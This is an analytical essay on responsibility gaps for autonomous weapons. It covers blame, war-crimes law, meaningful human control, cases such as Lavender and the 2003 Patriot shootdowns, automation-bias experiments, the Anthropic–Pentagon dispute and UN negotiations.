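The officials can't know which prisoners will die, but they can hardly claim that the deaths were unforeseeable. They should have to explain why they accepted the risk. If they have a good explanation, for example that human troops would have killed more prisoners, they don't deserve punishment. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller similarly argue that a death may be nobody's fault if the weapon met a tolerable standard of risk. People can therefore be answerable for a death without being guilty of anything.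 Sparrow's point about respect seems to require only answerability. When a soldier lawfully kills an enemy, someone can explain the killing, but nobody is guilty of a crime.

Other philosophers accept that there are gaps but deny that they are new or especially troubling. Oimann cites Patrick Taylor Smith, who argues that human soldiers also do things their commanders neither ordered nor expected. That is true, but a soldier who murders prisoners can stand trial himself, so his case doesn't leave the same kind of gap. Sebastian Köhler's comparison of autonomous weapons with trained animals is a closer analogy. If a police dog bites a bystander even though its handler took every precaution, the bite is an accident and nobody is to blame.

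The Cambridge chapter adds that people hold each other responsible partly to prevent further wrongs and partly to show respect for victims, and that both can be done without blaming anyone. Engineers can correct the software, and a funeral can honour the dead. The point about engineers is convincing. But a funeral seems to show little respect if the army that killed the men won't say why they died, and a public inquiry with an apology would show more.

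### Responsibility across an organisation

An inquiry into the killings on the road might find that the company had trained its software mostly on pictures of armed men. It might also find that testers had skipped the surrender scenarios to meet a deadline, a general had waived a review, and the colonel had ignored a warning about poor light. None of these people wanted to kill prisoners, but each did something wrong.

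Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (2013), thinks armies should assign responsibility for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons through the chain of command, which already divides responsibility among many people. Developers would be responsible to the extent that their design caused the killing, and officers and civilian officials to the extent that they enabled it or failed to prevent it. Schulzke thinks commanders can restrict autonomous weapons about as well as they can restrict soldiers, so they should be about as responsible for what the weapons do as they now are for what soldiers do.

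Conventional attacks already involve many people in this way. Oimann describes research by Merel Ekelhof on a planned F-16 strike with GPS-guided bombs. Other staff choose and check the target before take-off. The pilot enters the coordinates, flies within range and releases the bomb, without needing to see what it will hit. Few people would conclude that nobody is responsible for the strike.

One difficulty is that when many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to say how much blame each deserves. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Oimann insists that it is different from a responsibility gap, because the group is still responsible. That difference may not comfort the soldiers' relatives if ten people each receive a reprimand. Oimann also warns against blaming the colonel merely for her place in the hierarchy. Commanders usually train their subordinates, but people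 the colonel may never have met trained the aircraft. Schulzke's approach also cannot assign blame if everyone did their job well, because it only divides up faults that exist.

Lukas Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), thinks a gap of this sort never just happens. In his view, any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". An army chooses whether to buy a system that nobody understands, whether to keep tamper-resistant logs and whether a named person must accept each risk. Filler, who wrote the chapter for a research centre of the US Department of War, assigns duties accordingly:

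- Developers answer for limitations and biases they could have foreseen.
- Operators answer for using the system sensibly in the situation they face.
- Commanders answer for the decision to use it.
- States answer for the laws and institutions that govern it.

Filler also holds that a commander who can't explain when and why a system is reliable should not delegate lethal decisions to it. This is a good reply to Sparrow. If nobody can predict how the aircraft will treat prisoners, then sending it to attack infantry is already wrong, and whoever sends it is to blame for what follows. Filler and Sparrow would agree that the army shouldn't use the aircraft, but Filler could still hold someone responsible if it did.

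His word "any" is too strong, because even a careful institution can meet something that nobody had reason to expect. His naval example also shows less than he suggests. A captain who was asleep during a negligent collision can lose her command, because the navy expects captains to build crews that act responsibly without them. This policy gives captains a strong reason to train their crews well, but a captain can lose her command without deserving blame for every death in the collision. Likewise, an army could dismiss the colonel without showing that she was guilty.

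### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing volunteers beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. If a defence minister had signed such an agreement, the relatives of the men on the road would know whom to hold to account. A minister who expected punishment for the aircraft's mistakes would probably also insist on better testing.

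Agreeing to take the blame for a wrongful killing doesn't make a person blameworthy. No decent court would let an innocent volunteer serve a murderer's sentence. A minister who signs such an agreement may well deserve blame, but only for approving a dangerous weapon, and she would deserve it even if she had signed nothing.

Oimann places a proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard in the same category. In their "moral gambit", the people who design, develop or use an autonomous weapon know that it may behave unpredictably and accept responsibility for the results, hoping that nothing goes wrong. They must accept it voluntarily and be well informed about the weapon, and responsibility that comes only with a rank doesn't count.

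Taddeo and Blanchard allow this gambit only for weapons used without the intent to kill or permanently injure anyone, such as one that disables equipment. With a lethal weapon, they argue, the gamble would be on other people's lives. Under the rules of war, soldiers may have given up their right not to be killed deliberately, but they haven't agreed to die because someone else's gamble failed. So although the gambit is often listed among the solutions to Sparrow's problem, Taddeo and Blanchard, who proposed it, agree with him that armies shouldn't use the aircraft in his example.

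An artillery officer also gambles with lives, because some shells land in the wrong place. If that gamble can be permissible, it is not obvious why an equal risk from software never could be. Taddeo and Blanchard might answer that gunners can estimate how widely their shells will scatter, while nobody can list everything a learning system might do. This is a good reason to ground an untested autonomous aircraft, but a less convincing reason to ground one that has a long record under similar conditions and no longer learns between missions.

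### War crimes and command responsibility

Criminal law leaves a wider responsibility gap than morality does. Killing a soldier who has surrendered is a war crime under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. But the statute normally requires intent and knowledge, which means roughly that the accused meant to do the act and either meant to cause the result or knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events. A commander who knows only that there is a small risk that an autonomous weapon will do this probably doesn't meet the test.

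The aircraft on the road could have killed the soldiers in several different circumstances:

| What led to the killings | Who is morally to blame | Who is guilty of a war crime |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers deliberately made the aircraft attack people who surrender | The programmers, and anyone who knowingly used it this way | Probably the same people |
| The colonel knew it would attack these men after they surrendered, and sent it anyway | The colonel | The colonel |
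| The colonel ignored a warning that it often misses surrenders | The colonel | Unclear, because courts differ on recklessness |
| The testers forgot to check how it responds to surrender | The testers, and perhaps whoever approved their work | Probably nobody |
| Everyone took proper care | Probably nobody, though officials should explain the risk they accepted | Nobody |

Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. In the Galić case, the judges held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while the Rome Statute's general rule seems to require more. National law can cover some of the remaining cases. American military law, for example, punishes even negligent dereliction of duty.

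*Command responsibility* looks like an obvious solution because a commander can be guilty without having ordered or wanted the crime. A military commander is guilty if forces under her effective control commit crimes, she knew or should have known about them, and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or to have the offenders punished. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* describes how the legal scholar Neha Jain has examined whether this and other doctrines could fill the gap.

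Command responsibility fits human subordinates better than machines. It requires that a subordinate has committed a crime, and Thompson Chengeta argues, in Oimann's account, that an autonomous weapon can't commit one because it can't act consciously. It would also be hard to prove what the colonel should have known about software that even its makers can't fully predict. The doctrine still applies to the people who work with the aircraft. If the colonel learns that her operators are deliberately using it to kill prisoners and does nothing, she is guilty under command responsibility.

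A more direct remedy would be a law against recklessly deploying a weapon that kills protected people. Prosecutors could then charge the colonel who ignored the warning without treating the aircraft as one of her soldiers. Such a law would not apply to the careless testers unless it also covered negligence, and legislators may hesitate to make wartime mistakes punishable by prison.

### State responsibility and compensation without fault

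States can be responsible for violations even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Under the First Additional Protocol, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and may have to pay compensation if it breaks the rules. The violation generally doesn't have to be intentional. If the attack on the road was unlawful, the colonel's country is responsible for it even if the colonel is innocent.

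In practice, state responsibility helps victims less than it should. The state may argue that the attack was a reasonable mistake and therefore not a violation. Relatives can rarely sue a foreign state over its conduct in war, so they usually depend on their own government to pursue the claim. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for unlawful conduct in a war that had ended almost twenty years earlier.

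In 2016, Rebecca Crootof argued that states should be liable for "war torts" when their autonomous weapons cause serious violations of the law of war. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, as opposed to a crime, for which the state punishes someone. Many legal systems make companies that use explosives pay for the damage they cause, even if they were careful, because they chose a dangerous activity and can best afford its costs. Under Crootof's proposal, victims' families would likewise not have to show that anyone intended the killings or was careless.

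The proposal works even when everyone took proper care, a case in which the other solutions fail. It would also give states a financial reason to buy safer weapons. Oimann objects that money cannot satisfy the victims' resentment, because the problem is the inability to punish the right agent, not a lack of compensation. But an army can pay the families and still prosecute the colonel if she ignored a warning. A more serious worry is that a rich state might treat the payments as a minor cost of war, so the amounts would have to be large enough to matter.

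Families would also need evidence. Everyone who surrendered on the road may be dead, and the only record may be the aircraft's video, which belongs to the army that killed them. No-fault compensation therefore needs an independent body that can obtain the recordings. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) raises the concern that unclear responsibility will leave victims without a remedy, and suggests learning from how international law has dealt with landmines. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines asks states to help care for victims if they can, whether or not anyone knows who laid the mine. This aid is useful to survivors, but it is not an admission of wrongdoing.

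### Punishing a machine

Some writers would hold the machine responsible. Oimann cites Daniel Tigard, who suggests that people could restrict what a misbehaving system may do or rewrite the faulty parts of its code. Sparrow imagines penalties such as docking a robot's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it.

These measures could achieve some of what punishment does. Grounding the aircraft would protect other prisoners from it, though the army would have to ground every aircraft with the same software. Retraining might work better than it does with people, since engineers can copy a successful correction to the whole fleet overnight. A penalty signal during training can also make a system less likely to repeat an act. But scrapping one aircraft wouldn't deter the others. It might deter the army, which would lose an expensive aircraft, but the penalty would then be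 a fine on the army.

Punishing an autonomous aircraft would not make it suffer or feel remorse, since nothing seems to matter to it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Often no machine would be left to punish, because most small attack drones destroy themselves when they hit something.

Putting the machine on trial could also do harm. Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, whom Oimann cites, argue that under certain conditions some AI systems might meet even the mental requirements of a crime. If a court accepted this and convicted the aircraft, the company and the colonel could more easily shift blame onto it, and it couldn't testify against them.

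### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that many people do not reject the idea that a machine could be morally responsible, although Sparrow expected most would. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three surveys that described an AI, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot facing the same dilemma. The agent could launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack.

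Among respondents, 72% were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI and 51% about the drone. Those who were comfortable applied the same standard to machines and humans, and more than 80% said that the agent should launch the missile. This agreement is a little less impressive because it excludes people who thought it made no sense to judge a machine. They may have been nearly half of those asked about the drone.

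The same people blamed humans and machines differently once they learned what the agent had done. Malle and colleagues think this is because people are less likely to see a machine as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, that can justify a decision. For example, a human pilot can say he followed his superiors' advice, but people may be less willing to accept this justification for a drone.

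*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) reports a later experiment that used Sparrow's case and analysed answers from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human in half of the versions and an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions" in the other half. Each participant read one version and rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

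People thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, and held the general more responsible if he had sent the AI. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers varied:

| Country | Extra responsibility of a human pilot compared with the AI | Extra responsibility of the general for sending the AI |
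|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 1.22 | 0.73 |

The AI's overall average rating was nevertheless above the midpoint of the scale, and participants still assigned less responsibility to the general who sent it than to a human pilot. Kneer and Christen found no significant difference between the two versions in the average responsibility assigned to the general and the AI or pilot. People seem to have assigned about the same amount in both versions, but in one of them they gave a share to a machine, which can't bear responsibility. The story may have encouraged this by describing an AI that makes its own decisions, and participants might judge a drone with a faulty image classifier quite differently.

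Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed both humans and machines for violating norms, and that blaming one more led people to blame the other less. If the colonel's army persuades the public that the aircraft made its own decision, the public may therefore be readier to forgive her. The people who use such systems may also feel less responsible. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* describes an experiment in which military cadets playing drone operators reported less responsibility when they worked with an AI.

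None of these results shows who deserves blame, because people can be angry with an innocent officer, forgive a guilty one, or blame a drone that doesn't deserve it. John Danaher worries about a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone although nobody deserves it, and then either pick a scapegoat or lose trust in the courts. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that the desire to punish can't justify punishment when there is no clear candidate for blame. He thinks people should take responsibility for that desire, as they should for their unconscious biases. That seems right about the colonel who took every precaution. The experiments also suggest the opposite danger, that a colonel who ignored the warning will escape some of the blame because people assign it to her aircraft.

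## What human control requires

The most popular proposal for preventing responsibility gaps is to keep a person in control of the weapon. Someone who directs an attack and understands the weapon can stop it from bombing soldiers who surrender, and can answer for their deaths if she doesn't. The Red Cross has found broad agreement among governments that humans should keep control over selecting and attacking targets. Governments disagree about what a person has to know and do for control to be real, and about whether a treaty should require it.

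### Control and judgment

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude a person who merely presses a button whenever a light comes on. The US government's Directive 3000.09 instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

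An officer who aims a guided missile at a tank she can see satisfies both "meaningful human control" and the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment." If she instead plans a drone's mission carefully, launches the drone and lets it search for three days, she has exercised judgment, and the Pentagon could call the level appropriate, but she has no control over whom the drone attacks on the third day. "Meaningful" also implies a minimum for every weapon, whereas the "appropriate" level can vary and might sometimes be very low.

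At the United Nations, the United States has made a serious case for its choice of words, arguing that direct control over a weapon is not always the best way to carry out a commander's intentions. A pilot who drops an unguided bomb controls the release completely, but the wind may carry it to the wrong building. A bomb that steers itself is more likely to hit the building she chose. Automation can therefore make human judgment more effective. This example favours the US argument, though, because the pilot still chose the building.

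### Tracking and tracing

An engineer can't work out what to build from either phrase. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to fix this with two conditions adapted from a theory of free will. According to that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe phobia may see a good reason to go outside and help someone but be unable to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and ask whether the whole process responds to reasons.

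Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. A system that meets it would detect children near the target and hold fire if there were any, and would correctly report none if there weren't. One correct result isn't enough, because the condition also covers what the system would do in other circumstances. Researchers once found that an image classifier told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. A drone trained on pictures of enemy tanks in winter could make the same mistake, and people might not notice until the snow had melted.

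The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for it. Suppose the programmers know that a drone often fails to recognize when people are surrendering, but assume that the commander is responsible for using it safely. The commander accepts this responsibility but overestimates what the drone can do. Although everyone means well, nobody meets the condition.

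Under these conditions, a commander who knows that a drone can't recognise surrender, and sends it to wipe out a surrounded unit for that reason, has meaningful human control over it. The drone does what she wants and she understands what she is doing, so her control ensures that someone is to blame. Campaigners may be surprised that this counts as meaningful control, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept it, since they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable conduct.

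The vaguest word in the tracking condition is "relevant". If a commander orders an attack on a hospital and the drone refuses, it hasn't responded to his reasons, but it may have responded to those of the lawmakers who protected hospitals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people must settle whose reasons count for each kind of system, and how reliably it must respond to them. An army can't settle these questions from their account alone, but the account is a better guide to what it should ask about a weapon than the phrase "in the loop".

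### Approving, supervising and setting limits

An officer in charge of drones that find and attack armoured vehicles around a town could approve each strike, watch the drones and stop mistaken strikes, or set limits beforehand and let them operate unsupervised.

Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, think a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. An officer who approves each strike can notice things that the software misses, such as a crew climbing out of a vehicle with their hands up, but only if the picture shows the crew clearly and she has time to look. She also needs to know the software's weaknesses. If it tends to mistake tractors for armoured vehicles at dusk and nobody has told her, she may in good faith approve an attack on a farmer.

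When a human operator has a veto, drones attack unless she stops them. Suppose she supervises 30 drones, and each finds a target every ten minutes. That makes three attacks a minute, so she has 20 seconds to judge each one if they are evenly spaced, and less if several come at once. If she looks away or the enemy jams her radio, the attacks go ahead. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, mentions this problem of supervising systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. A veto is more useful for a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles, because the crew mainly has to keep it switched off when friendly aircraft are nearby.

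Setting limits in advance means restricting what the drones may attack, where, and for how long. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders can control an autonomous weapon in this way if they follow NATO's targeting procedures, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require a person to be close to the attack in time or space. But they doubt that following today's procedures is enough, because a commander would have to understand a great deal about the weapon. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could hack it, and whether anyone could switch it off immediately.

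Limits can also make a weapon's task easier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists. A city could keep it under control by giving it a separate lane. The military equivalent is to confine a drone to an empty valley. An officer who does this with a drone she knows well may have more control than a colleague who approves a hundred strikes an hour in a town.

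### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known allegation that people approved targets without real control over the choice concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who had used it. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. According to the magazine, officers mostly checked that the target was a man, although the army had found that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

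At 20 seconds per name, an officer could approve 100 names in 33 minutes, and about ten of them would be mistakes. Checking that the target was male would catch the error if a woman was using a militant's phone, but not if the militant's brother was using it. On this account, the officers were in the loop but did almost nothing to make the system respond to the facts.

The account is disputed. The Israeli military says that analysts examine each target independently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a later Washington Post investigation and argues that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

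If they are right, the moral problem lies in the commanders' rules rather than in officers' inattention. A commander who knows that one name in ten is wrong and accepts this satisfies the tracing condition rather well. He can't blame the software, and he should have to explain why he thought that many mistakes acceptable. Giving each officer five minutes instead of 20 seconds would help only if the rules also required better evidence.

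### Two Patriot shootings

The American air-defence system Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, counts these as two of the system's 11 engagements against supposed ballistic missiles, or 18%. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has more than 35 years' experience with such systems, had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992.

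On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile crew's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself, and when no reply came, they fired. The aircraft's transponder had probably lost power without warning the pilot.

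The crew followed their Army training, which the British inquiry found had taught Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". But the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. Nobody had trained the crew to recognise false alarms, and they couldn't see the wider air picture because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence by the crew.

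After this, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before the system could fire. Less than two weeks later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the units ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare. But the units were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired immediately and destroyed an American F-18.

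The second shooting is the better argument against relying on a person in the loop. The new procedure worked as designed, since the system could not fire until a human deliberately ordered it to. But the man who gave the order either didn't know or had forgotten what it would do. He could have prevented the attack, but he lacked the understanding that the tracing condition requires.

Hawley blames the Army for trusting the system naively and training its crews badly. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the Army bought the software, and argues that Patriot's users and the contractors who developed it had too little contact. Both explanations are plausible, and they suggest different remedies. Better training would have helped the officer remember which mode the units were in. Earlier contact with users might have led the contractors to design a system that required separate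 commands for preparing to fire and for firing.

The crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner after rejecting correct information from their computer, so it would not be safe to conclude that crews should trust computers less.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

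Participants changed their answer in 23% of these rounds. When the advice came from an AI, the people least familiar with the technology switched 19% of the time, those in the middle 29% and the most familiar 22%. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge of AI become overconfident in it, while those with more learn its limits.

This is a sensible explanation, but changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five answers right, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to listen to advice. The 23% therefore measures how easily advice influenced people, not how often it misled them.

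A follow-up by Kahn and colleagues measured errors directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice:

| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
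| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was correct, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow bad advice. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the adviser's testing status made almost no difference to the public. Tracing requires this sort of understanding. The cadets were also better at the task, but they still did better when the researchers accounted for this. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the results, though they can't prove it.

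Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, but the row probably overstates how often people rejected good advice. The number of rounds is about what one would expect if the researchers counted every easy round with AI advice, including those in which a participant had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on both experiments, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets are "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment may also underestimate the danger, because participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer with a list of recommended targets sees the machine's answer first. One simple safeguard would be to hide the software's label until the officer has looked at the picture and said what she sees.

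Human oversight can fail even when a system is very accurate. Earlier research found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied, presumably because they stopped checking. If software is right 999 times out of 1,000, the officer who approves its targets will rarely see a mistake and may not be looking for one when it occurs.

### A new US directive and the Anthropic dispute

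The American rules on human judgment may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* explains that it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so it is unclear whether the directive's phrase about human judgment will survive. The memorandum requires AI systems to respect the chain of command, as AP reports, and to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A military could meet these requirements without a person approving each attack.

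The memorandum also covers companies that want to set their own limits. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with firms that repeatedly act against the new policy, and to make sure that no supplier can disable an AI system or prevent its use. These instructions closely resemble the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models.

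Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes. When talks failed in February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries.

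Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as reported in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it for military work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

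The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude to prevent uses the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but considered them irrelevant under this law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

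The court didn't have to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, or how much control people should keep over such a weapon. The Pentagon has a good argument that governments, not suppliers, should make the rules for armed forces, and a commander can't fully control a weapon that a company could disable mid-battle. But the developer may know more than anyone about how the software fails. If it believes its model can't select targets safely, refusing to sell it for that purpose is responsible. An army that wants to meet the tracing condition should want to hear the developer's reasons.

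### The Geneva mandate

Most governments want international rules on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states in the United Nations General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Such resolutions put pressure on governments but don't bind them.

The formal talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. Before the review conference of 16 to 21 November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

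Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, since the states opposed to binding rules have agreed to help write a text but not to be bound by it.

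### Whether existing law is enough

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing international humanitarian law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report cited in Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who decides to fire?"). The American case is stronger than its critics often allow. The law already forbids attacks on civilians and weapons that can't distinguish them from soldiers, whatever technology an army uses. A ban written for today's drones might also cover a future weapon that recognised surrender better than any soldier. A treaty would also be hard to verify, because an autonomous drone and a semi-autonomous one can be physically identical. A country that obeyed the treaty could end up fighting one that had secretly switched its drones to autonomous operation.

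Supporters of a treaty agree that existing law applies, but think it leaves too much open. It requires commanders to take feasible precautions but sets no limit on how long a weapon may search after anyone last checked the area. One army could limit its drones to twenty minutes and another to three days, and both could claim to comply. The UN human rights office also warns, in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), that weapons which target people could increasingly reach armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them.

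The Red Cross has proposed rules that would fill some of these gaps. The rules would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. They would limit the types of target, the area and the duration of use for all other autonomous weapons, and require an effective way to deactivate them. With such rules, states could avoid much of the argument about what "meaningful" means. The rules would permit a gun that shoots down missiles but forbid a drone that hunts infantry, even one that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, so anyone who cares only about a weapon's conduct may find them too strict.

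The American position is convincing about attacks that are already clearly illegal, but it doesn't settle how much control a commander must keep in less obvious cases, where an agreed limit on search times would help. Such a limit would be hard to verify, but a rule that foreign inspectors can't check may still influence what an army buys, how it trains its officers and whom its own courts prosecute.

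If states keep failing to reach consensus, the willing ones could write a treaty elsewhere. They did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997, and most of the world joined. The United States, Russia and China did not, and Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, probably sooner, because Russia and Ukraine are already using the technology against each other.

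## Whether being killed by a machine violates human dignity

The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate they are. Many supporters of such a ban say that nobody should die because a machine selected them. They say such a death violates human dignity, the worth every person has by being human.

Suppose a soldier is walking alone on a track a few kilometres behind the front, with a rifle on his shoulder. A drone searching the area for infantry identifies him correctly and kills him. No civilian is nearby, and international humanitarian law would have allowed an enemy sniper to shoot him. If sending the drone wronged him, the reason has to be that a machine picked him out, since the drone made no mistake and he was a lawful target.

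### What dignity could mean here

Writers on autonomous weapons use the word for several different claims the soldier might have:

- He should not be treated as a mere object. The drone's software registers a warm upright shape carrying something long, which is a data point and not a person.
- Someone who grasps what a life is should consider his death before it happens. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, describes the problem as violence by something without consciousness against a being that has it.
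- He should have a chance of mercy, meaning that an enemy could look at him and decide to let him live.

An attacker can respect one of these claims and ignore another. A torturer may know exactly what a life is and still use his victim as an object. A gunner may agonise before shelling a crossroads, but the soldiers there have no chance of mercy because he can't see them.

### Heyns and Asaro on human decisions

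Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, brought the argument into diplomacy in 2013, when he was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. His report to the United Nations Human Rights Council contains reasoning that runs roughly like this:

1. Killing is acceptable, even in war, only if a human being decides on it and takes on the moral cost of each life lost.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, no human being does this for that person's death.
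3. So it is wrong to let such a weapon kill anyone, including enemy fighters, however accurate it is.

Heyns was more cautious than some of the campaigners who quote him. He presented the conclusion as a question for states to answer, and recommended moratoria until they had agreed on a framework. He also accepted that robots might sometimes follow the law better than soldiers, and mentioned the view that armies could then have a duty to use them. But he thought that if killing by machine is wrong in itself, no number of lives saved could justify it.

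The first premise is too strong, since a machine-gunner facing a charge doesn't deliberate about each man. Heyns seems to have known this, because he worried about losing a moment of deliberation only where deliberation is feasible. The second premise depends on what counts as deciding. The officer who sent the drone decided that soldiers on this track should die, though she never considered this particular soldier.

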